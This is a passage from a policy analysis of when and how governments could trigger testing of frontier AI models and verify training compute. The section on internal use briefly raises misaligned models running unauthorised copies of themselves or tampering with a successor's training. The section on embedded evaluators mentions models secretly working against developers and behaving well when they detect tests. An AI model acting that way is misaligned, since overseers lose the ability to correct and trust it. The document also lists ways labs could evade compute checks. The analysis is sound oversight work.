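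The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

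METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the true rate is 1.9 times the usual pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, a substantial part of a doubling. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. At twice the usual pace, effective compute would quadruple about every 2.6 months.

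METR also examined the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. One of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The margin of error is too wide for any measurement to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whoever makes the judgement has to decide which side to err on.

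The public cannot reproduce that judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

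The commercial reason is plausible, since a description of how to do research faster is worth a lot to a rival. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from competitors and the public, but a government body could examine it under a duty of secrecy.

### Using a milestone to start a government test

A government could build a trigger from methods developers already use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if a model comes close to a level of concern. They can also measure perplexity on scientific texts during training.

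In the first stage, the developer would run a short set of automated tests at fixed points in training. A score above an alert level would start the second stage, a full evaluation with expert testers. If that evaluation found the dangerous ability, or could not rule it out, the developer would have to notify the government and give it access to the model.

The alert level for a checkpoint has to be low enough to allow for gains from later training. Suppose officials consider a finished model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. In the earlier illustration with software bugs, the rest of training multiplied a checkpoint's score by up to six, so the alert for a checkpoint should be set at 10%. The example lab runs the tests after every 10^25 operations, or about every two weeks.

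| Day of the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 14.5 | The checkpoint completes 6% of the tasks |
| 29 | The next checkpoint completes 11%, above the alert level |
| 32 | The developer has prepared a copy and starts the full evaluation |
| 46 | The evaluation cannot rule out the dangerous ability |
| 48 | The government receives notice and access |
| 62 | Government testers finish, two days after the end of pretraining |

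The government would learn of the problem almost three weeks after the alert. A better rule would require notice at the time of the alert and let officials choose whether to wait for the developer's results. If they joined on day 32, they could finish on day 46. This rule would produce more false alarms, but a short notice takes little time to read, and a small agency could reserve its testers for the most worrying alerts.

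A capability milestone stops being a useful trigger once models have passed it. OpenAI had already rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for hacking, so an alert set at that level would go off for almost every new model it trains. Officials would need a series of milestones and would have to move the alert to the next one each time models passed the current one.

For AI research, the low-effort indicator could be the growth of a capability index and the date when most staff first received each model. A government might call for a full assessment when a company's index had grown for six months at 1.5 times its historical rate. METR's study took roughly 28 person-weeks, so even a small agency could carry out a few such assessments each year.

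### Who looks, and who decides what counts

A developer learns that a model has an ability only by testing for it, so the first test has to be triggered by something other than a capability milestone, such as a number of operations, a fall in loss or a calendar date. The problem is worst for milestones that measure the pace of research. One of OpenAI's two Critical indicators is progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before the indicator confirmed the change. OpenAI's other indicator, a superhuman research agent, should give earlier warning, but it also has to be tested for.

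A rule that applies only after a positive result also rewards developers for testing half-heartedly or late. The remedy is to make the duty apply unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability, so that the developer has to test well to avoid the duty. OpenAI did this in effect with Astra. Anthropic took a similar course when it found its research threshold hard to rule out. It committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model met the threshold.

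Developers also write the definitions and can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were useful. In April, for example, it clarified that the twofold threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities and not to its researchers' productivity, which is much easier to double. In informal polls, staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

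Other changes are harder to judge from outside. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. He expects the company to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Google DeepMind can raise an alert threshold if it decides a model is still far from the critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the policy, criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival.

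Companies have to change their definitions of capability milestones as they learn more about the risks. A government could allow this but hold each training run to the definitions in force when it began, so that a developer couldn't change them partway through. It could also write its own milestones, which would let officials compare companies.

Fixed public tests would give every developer the same target, but developers could train on the questions. A testing body could publish the type of task and the scoring method, keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

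Outside evaluators can judge evidence that standard tests don't capture. METR found that a public report understated the acceleration, which readers could not have learned from the report alone. But Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information and redact its findings, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with a legal right of access and a duty to give the government an unredacted report would not face that risk.

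## Testing before internal use, at fixed intervals, and by evaluators inside the lab

Compute thresholds, loss milestones and capability milestones all require someone to measure a model before any duty begins. A government could avoid this by asking for a test whenever the developer's staff are about to start using a new model, or by testing whatever models the developer has when a fixed date arrives. It could also keep evaluators inside the developer all the time.

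### What counts as first internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report on governing internal deployment, argues for watching this stage and concentrates on two dangers. A company might use a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in its own AI research, or a small group might gain great power from AI that nobody outside the company knows about. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of the first danger: a model could start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

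A release has a date, but staff start using a model gradually. The example lab might go through these steps:

| Day | Event | Definition of internal use that it meets |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | A few researchers chat with the pretrained model | Any use outside a test |
| 66 | The model starts grading training examples for the next model | Use in building the next model |
| 75 | The model works for hours without anyone approving each step | Autonomy |
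| 84 | The model can change the lab's main code and start jobs on its cluster | Access to code and compute |
| 93 | More than 50 employees use it | Number of staff |

The first and last definitions give dates a month apart. A count of staff is the easiest to check but is a poor measure of danger, because one researcher can run thousands of agents. With 1% of the cluster, the example lab's model could write about 17 billion tokens a day for one user. Use in building the next model is closest to the danger of runaway AI research, but what counts as such use is unclear. An engineer who asks the model to fix a bug in the training code is arguably already using it that way.

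Access to code and compute is a better legal trigger because someone at the company has to grant it, which leaves a dated record, and because it gives the model the means to do damage. A law could require a government test before a model first gets that access or first works unsupervised outside a sandbox. It could also set a limit on total internal use, to catch a lab that uses a model heavily without giving it special permissions. The companies' own policies are less exact. OpenAI's framework refers to "large-scale" internal use, and Google DeepMind's refers to "high-risk" use.

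Even the earliest of these definitions would trigger testing too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September was still being trained, and thieves can steal a checkpoint before any employee has used it.

### Reviews and waiting periods

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A government could require the company to tell officials when it schedules the first review and to send them the same evidence that its own reviewers see. This would settle the timing without a new definition, but OpenAI could change what the review covers, and a company without such a review would have nothing to report.

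In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks each time they started training it or using it internally.

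Under Amodei's outline, government agencies or third parties they license would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the second part of Parekh's commentary, describes this as close to a licence to train. The outline would cover even a model that its developer never meant to sell, unlike the American bills that require access before release or deployment.

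Amodei proposes a speed limit under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff can use the model for safety and security work but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

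The length of the wait determines whether evaluators can finish testing before it ends. The example lab finishes training on day 90. If evaluators need two days to prepare and two weeks to test, they will have results on day 106, two days after a 14-day wait would end. A 60-day wait would last until day 150, leaving more than six weeks to fix a problem and test again.

A wait that begins when training ends also does not clearly cover unfinished versions of a model, and in the table above, the lab was using its model to help develop a successor by day 66. Unless a legislature extended the wait to checkpoints, developers could do their research with a version saved the day before training ended.

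In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how, and how much, they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

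Officials could use such a disclosure to see where internal use was affecting the speed of research and decide where to test first. But it would need a common measure, because staff estimates of their own speed, like those METR collected at Anthropic, can far exceed actual progress. Companies could report less subjective figures, such as the share of experiments that AI agents start on their own, or the share of computing power those experiments use.

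### The burden on research and the charge of capture

A test before every internal use would slow ordinary research. Amodei's outline reduces this burden by limiting the wait to models much stronger than earlier ones. The lab can also keep using its previous model during the wait. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. In a 60-day wait, the lab then loses the equivalent of 30 days of unaided progress. This loss matters because, as Amodei notes, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is one reason to impose the wait on all of them at once.

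David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, objects to the whole approach. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules to protect it from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic". He thinks product liability should keep developers in check, without a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

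The charge of capture has some merit. Anthropic already does much of what the law would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. The company has also been lobbying on the details. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft bill, obtained by Politico, that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. A threshold this high would rarely stop a company from training or releasing a model.

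Other parts of the plan fit the charge of self-interest less well. Small companies would be exempt until they approached the frontier, and a limit on much stronger models would bind the leaders first. Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can be stricter, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Still, a proposal can both serve a company's interests and be good policy, so a legislature should judge the rules separately from the motives and write the definitions itself.

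Product liability is a weak substitute for testing before internal use. It gives a company a reason to be careful about what it sells, but a model used only internally has no customers to sue over defects. People outside the company could sue if such a model harmed them, but only after the damage. Amodei believes the country needs both liability and regulation. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

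### Testing on fixed dates

Testing at fixed intervals avoids the argument over definitions. Testers could examine a developer's most capable model every three months, whether or not the developer has started or finished a training run. Suppose the example lab starts training on 10 January and the government tests on the first day of each quarter.

| Date | What the lab does | What testers find |
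|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Prepares its training run | Last year's model |
| 24 January | Crosses 10^25 operations | |
| 11 March | Finishes pretraining | |
| 1 April | Is 21 days into reinforcement learning | An unfinished model |
| 10 April | Finishes training and starts internal use | |
| 20 May | Replaces the model with a stronger version after more reinforcement learning | |
| 1 July | Uses the stronger version | That version, after six weeks of use |
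| 10 July | Starts using a special version trained for hacking | |
| 15 September | Deletes the special version | |
| 1 October | Uses the general model | The general model only |

The April test is well timed, nine days before internal use begins, though a low score might only mean that reinforcement learning had not finished. The July test is late, and no test covers the hacking model. If the start of internal use is unrelated to the testing dates, the next quarterly test comes about 45 days later on average and at most three months later.

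A lab that knows the test dates could also start and finish sensitive work between visits. One remedy is to test on a random day each quarter, with little notice. The hacking model existed for 67 of the 92 days from July to September, so a random visit would have had about a 73% chance of finding it. Another remedy is to require developers to keep the final weights of every model they used heavily since the last test, along with records of what each one did. Stored weights are a target for thieves, so developers should be allowed to delete them once the testers have finished.

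Regular tests are easy for an agency to plan. With five developers, a quarterly schedule means 20 tests a year, about half as many as the loss trigger would have required at the pace of 2026. Some would find nothing new, but testers could shorten those. The more serious problem is that three months is a long time when research is speeding up. At twice the usual pace, quarterly tests would be less frequent than tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's old trigger.

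Reports can be more frequent than tests because they take less effort. California's summaries of internal-use risks and Anthropic's own risk reports already follow a regular schedule, but outside review adds a delay. On 8 May, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. An official who waited for that review would have read about models that were already months old.

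In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that a company report every two weeks on how it divides its computing power. The company would record the chip-hours behind every job and details such as who ran it and which model it used. It would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. In their example, research on capabilities takes 64% of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it classed as unrelated to capabilities.

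Dean and Larsen designed these reports to verify a slowdown in AI research, but the reports would also help with testing. They would show which research jobs a model had started, so an auditor could check whether a developer had kept to a waiting period. A sudden rise in one model's internal use could prompt an early visit. Separating safety work from capabilities work is the weak point, since much safety work also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would work against a company determined to cheat, though they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

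### Evaluators inside the lab

Evaluators based permanently inside a company would not have to wait for a date or a threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

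Anthropic began hosting evaluators in October, when it gave a team from METR a workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to see information that it will not publish, such as details of its training and computing power, and then tell the public what they conclude.

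OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on the same day that Amodei proposed it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four pilot projects, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The projects focus on models during training and internal use, a period that tests at launch miss.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Time or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
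| METR | Misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These evaluators have access that outside testers normally lack. Depending on the project, OpenAI gives them checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and lets them talk to the engineers responsible. METR can sample checkpoints from the run it is studying and read records of what the model did during training. These records show behaviour in ordinary training, which partly avoids the problem of models behaving well because they have detected a test.

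But OpenAI decides what access each project gets, and that access appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the September agreement with the White House but fall short of Altman's promise. He still welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to allow them.

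A project with limited time or scope also needs a trigger, because someone has to choose which six weeks or which training run it covers. The evaluators would miss a model that the company started to use a month after they left, just as a quarterly tester would. Only access that continues from one model to the next removes the need for a trigger.

### What evaluators may publish and who pays them

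*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR's November assessment of the company's research speed shows how extensive these redactions can be. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

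Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar, with an added restriction on publishing what employees say. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but it could also keep officials from learning of a danger while the model is in use.

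None of the announced terms includes a separate report to a government, so officials would read the same edited version as everyone else, at the same time. Amodei's legislation would go further by requiring companies to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for this work. METR accepts only access and computing credits from developers for its risk assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget. If that money pays for most evaluations, the evaluators will depend financially on the industry they examine.

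Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pay will compromise the independence of evaluators inside the lab. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab's staff earn to eventually apply for a job there, while those who earn as much will owe their salaries to the same investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

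Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticises METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. He also thinks it has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

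METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. An evaluator under the company's control would probably not have published METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February and August risk reports. OpenAI's terms for its evaluators also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may slow the movement of staff that worries Karpf. The objection about authority remains, because METR can criticise a decision to use a model internally but cannot stop or delay it, and METR has access only as long as the company allows it.

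A government could provide that authority by employing evaluators itself or by giving private ones a legal right to stay. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, 30 evaluators, six at each of five companies, would cost $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's current budget. A fee on the companies could pay for them without letting any company choose its own evaluators. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from such fees.

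Secrecy would also be easier to handle, because government evaluators could send officials an unredacted report and publish a shorter one. The evaluators would still be a security risk, because anyone with access to weights or training methods can leak them. That risk is lower if they work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, than if the company sends a copy of the weights to a government laboratory.

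Permanent evaluators could also improve the other two approaches. They would see when a model first got access to the company's code, and could notify the government that day instead of leaving the company to interpret a definition. They could also monitor models that appear and disappear between quarterly tests, such as the hacking model in the example.

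## How a government would know that a trigger had been met

Evaluators based inside a lab can notify officials only about labs that let them in. For any other lab, a government has to rely on the developer's own report unless it can learn about a training run another way. Erben and colleagues distinguish between a developer that reports a run but understates its size and one that leaves the run out altogether. An understated report is easier to catch because officials know which run to examine.

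### Chip sales, buildings and electricity

Training a frontier model takes a large amount of specialised hardware, which is harder to hide than software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that outsiders can measure compute and that only a few companies have much of it. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

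A government could require chip makers to record their buyers, and chip owners to report resales. The records would show which labs had enough chips to cross a compute threshold, but not how the labs used them. They would also omit smuggled chips and chips that a state kept secret in military data centres.

Satellite pictures can show a large data centre under construction, and the electricity company knows how much power it draws. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the example lab's 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts. An official could use that figure to estimate the number of chips, then calculate that the cluster performed at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, if every chip ran at peak speed throughout. The true total was 6.2 × 10^25. The official would know that the lab could have crossed the European threshold, and perhaps the Californian one, but might not be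 able to tell from power use alone whether the lab had spent those 90 days training a model or running a chatbot.

Electricity records are more useful for checking a report that a developer has already made. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's two counts of training compute, one from the model and one from the hardware, with a third estimate based on energy use. They would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 operations might report 9 × 10^24 without raising suspicion. The comparison also fails if the developer falsifies all its records consistently.

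### Records held by cloud companies

Many labs rent their chips, and the cloud companies that own them keep detailed records for billing and maintenance. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks has probably carried out a large training run. The cloud company can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the rental time, but this again gives only an upper limit on the computation used for training, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. Data on traffic between the chips would narrow the estimate.

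Erben and colleagues also discuss "know your customer" rules, like those for banks. Cloud companies would have to identify large customers, find out who owns them and ask what they want the compute for. Ansari notes that such rules suit training better than the use of finished models, because training customers are few and book chips for long periods, while requests to run a model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software.

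Cloud records are no help if a lab owns its data centres, and they are less trustworthy if the lab and the cloud company belong to the same group. If a lab split its work among several cloud companies, a regulator would have to combine their records. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which is a further difficulty for the European Union. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm their figures. This would let honest developers prove their reports, but it would not catch dishonest ones because they would not ask for confirmation.

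### Shavit's scheme for checking a training history

A government cannot tell from records of chips, power and rentals which model a training run produced. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to connect a model to the chips that trained it. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit wanted to let governments enforce rules on training, and check each other's compliance with a treaty, while developers kept their models and data confidential. The scheme covers specialised data-centre chips but not consumer devices.

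1. A government tracks the ownership of advanced chips, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The chip can store a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights but will match only the same weights later.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the code, the settings, the data in the order of use, and regular checkpoints.
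4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their snapshots. The developer has to account for each one with the transcript of a run that would have produced those weights.
5. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the transcript. They start from one checkpoint, follow the recorded steps and see whether they arrive at the next.
6. Once inspectors trust the transcript, they can calculate the run's training compute or test the model that resulted.

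The chip register stops a developer from training on hardware that inspectors don't know about. The snapshots make it hard to leave out a run, and the reruns make it hard to falsify the history of a forbidden run so that it looks harmless.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by sampling chips at random. Suppose a country has 2 million advanced chips and the example lab secretly uses its 20,000, or 1% of the total, for a training run. If every chip in the run kept a snapshot, inspectors who read 300 random chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. If the lab used 2,000 chips for ten times as long, inspectors would have to read about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

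Rerunning the example lab's whole 90-day run would cost another $86 million. But if the lab saved a checkpoint every hour, inspectors could rerun 20 of the 2,160 hourly segments for about $800,000. The inspectors would have an 88% chance of catching at least one falsified segment if the lab had falsified 10% of them, but only an 18% chance if it had falsified 1%. Saving hourly checkpoints would require the lab to store more than 4,000 terabytes of weights.

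Repeating the same training run on different machines gives slightly different weights because of rounding, so inspectors have to accept a close match. A skilled cheat might construct a false transcript that stayed within the permitted margin. Ruling this out requires progress on proof of learning, a way to show that a particular training process produced a particular model. Inspectors also need chips whose firmware the owner cannot alter, which is difficult to ensure.

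Another weakness of using snapshots to trigger testing is that inspectors find out about a run after it has happened, perhaps after staff have begun using the model. Snapshots would therefore work best alongside a duty to notify. Officials would learn when to test from the developer's report, and the risk of a later inspection would give the developer a reason to report honestly.

### What later work has achieved

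Researchers have since looked for evidence that does not depend on a chip's own firmware. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the cable to measure the current flowing into an AI chip, recording 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson then built a detection program from examples of idling and running a model, to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in any of five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds.

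The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on the example lab's 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Officials could ignore isolated alarms, however, because a large run would set off thousands at once. A more serious flaw is that the program learns from a recording of permitted work, so if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can accept training as normal. Current can show that a chip is training a model, but not which model or how capable that model is.

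Network traffic carries more information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, so that the operator can prove it ran no undeclared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system for rival states. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic, and the operator keeps the original data. An auditor later picks a random sample, which the operator must submit to a secure computer. That computer gives the auditor only an answer in an agreed format. Both designs deal with clusters the auditor already knows about.

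Cryptography can help identify which model is in use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so a company that proved one response in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to its computing costs. The proofs cover only the responses that an auditor asks about, so they can't rule out that another model was running on other chips.

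David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, writes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that these tools are not yet ready for use. He expects that if countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. A testing trigger can tolerate more uncertainty than a treaty between rivals, because missing one training run would not give an adversary a decisive lead. Domestic regulators can also fine a developer whose records turn out to be false.

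### Auditing a company's compute

The fortnightly compute reports that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 would be based on the company's own job records, which an outside auditor would check. For a research job, the records would include the code, the data and any AI agent that started it. For internal use of a model, they would list any AI research jobs that the model launched.

Because companies use several kinds of chip, they would convert all the chip-hours into a common unit. AI classifiers and staff would then identify which jobs counted as capabilities research, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware had been idle. Each published report would include an estimated error rate and the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where misreporting has consequences. A company could first include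 them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures or a regulatory filing.

Dean and Larsen expect companies under pressure to look for ways around the rules, some of which would not require an outright lie. A company could do its research on computers that the report does not cover, or classify work on capabilities as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing would limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure, but that figure does not come from a trial. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

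An error of 6% is small for checking whether a company has halved its research on capabilities, but large for ruling out a run above a fixed number of operations. Six per cent of the example lab's chips is 1,200, which would take 241 days to reach 10^25 operations. At a company with a million such chips, the same share could perform 10^26 operations in 48 days. The largest companies could therefore pass such an audit and still hide a run above the American thresholds.

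*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to establish both that the known chips did what the company claims and that the company has no others. The job records help mainly with the known chips. The auditor would need chip sales records, cloud records and power data to look for others.

### Staff and inspectors

Employees know things that a power meter cannot measure, such as a model's test scores, its purpose and whether managers have delayed a report. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the possible means of verification. It is cheap and could expose a violation of any trigger.

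But officials still have to investigate an employee's report. More than two dozen people told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had powerful unreleased models, yet readers learned nothing exact about the models' size or abilities. In a small, secretive lab, few people may know all the facts, and managers could easily guess who had talked.

Legal protection for employees who report a training run depends on their role and on what the law requires of developers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An engineer who only runs the cluster might have to rely on general employment law. No American law requires a developer to announce a training run, so an employee who revealed one might be disclosing a trade secret without exposing any offence. If developers had a duty to notify the government, staff could report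 a failure to do so as a breach of the law.

Inspectors with a right of entry can gather evidence on a lead by counting chips, comparing the job records with the electricity bill, interviewing engineers and testing the checkpoints they find. The EU's AI Office has broad powers to demand documents and access to models, while its American counterpart depends on the company's consent. Even a thorough inspection cannot prove that a model does not exist. Barnett notes that weights are easy to copy and that an outsider may be unable to confirm that a developer has deleted every copy. The example model's 2 terabytes would fit on one portable drive.

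### What weakens checks on compute

Most of these checks assume that a dangerous model requires a large cluster in one place, but developers can also train a model across several sites. If the example lab divided its chips among ten buildings and each site sent a full 2-terabyte set of updates once an hour, each would send about 4.4 gigabits per second on average, which is ordinary traffic for a data centre. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but thinks a competent developer might disguise the transfers.

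Falling compute needs are a more lasting problem for detection. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. On the example lab's chips, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today requires about 9,600 chips for a month. A year later, training an equally capable model for a month would require 3,200 chips at the slowest rate and 160 at the fastest. Officials can find a building with 3,200 advanced chips, but 160 would fit in a small server room and be harder to find.

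A government may easily find a lab's cluster but still not know whether it is training a model, because the same chips can also run experiments or serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from customer use, because the model spends much of this stage writing attempts at tasks, much as it writes answers for customers. A monitoring system that allowed all text generation could miss much of this stage, though it might still detect the steps that update the weights.

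According to Barnett, a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Heavy internal use still takes many chips, but a few researchers could use a dangerous model on a handful. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models and found none adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

### What outsiders can check for each trigger

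| Trigger | What officials could learn from outside | What they would need from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Whether a lab has enough chips, and the most they could have computed | The actual total and the runs that went into it |
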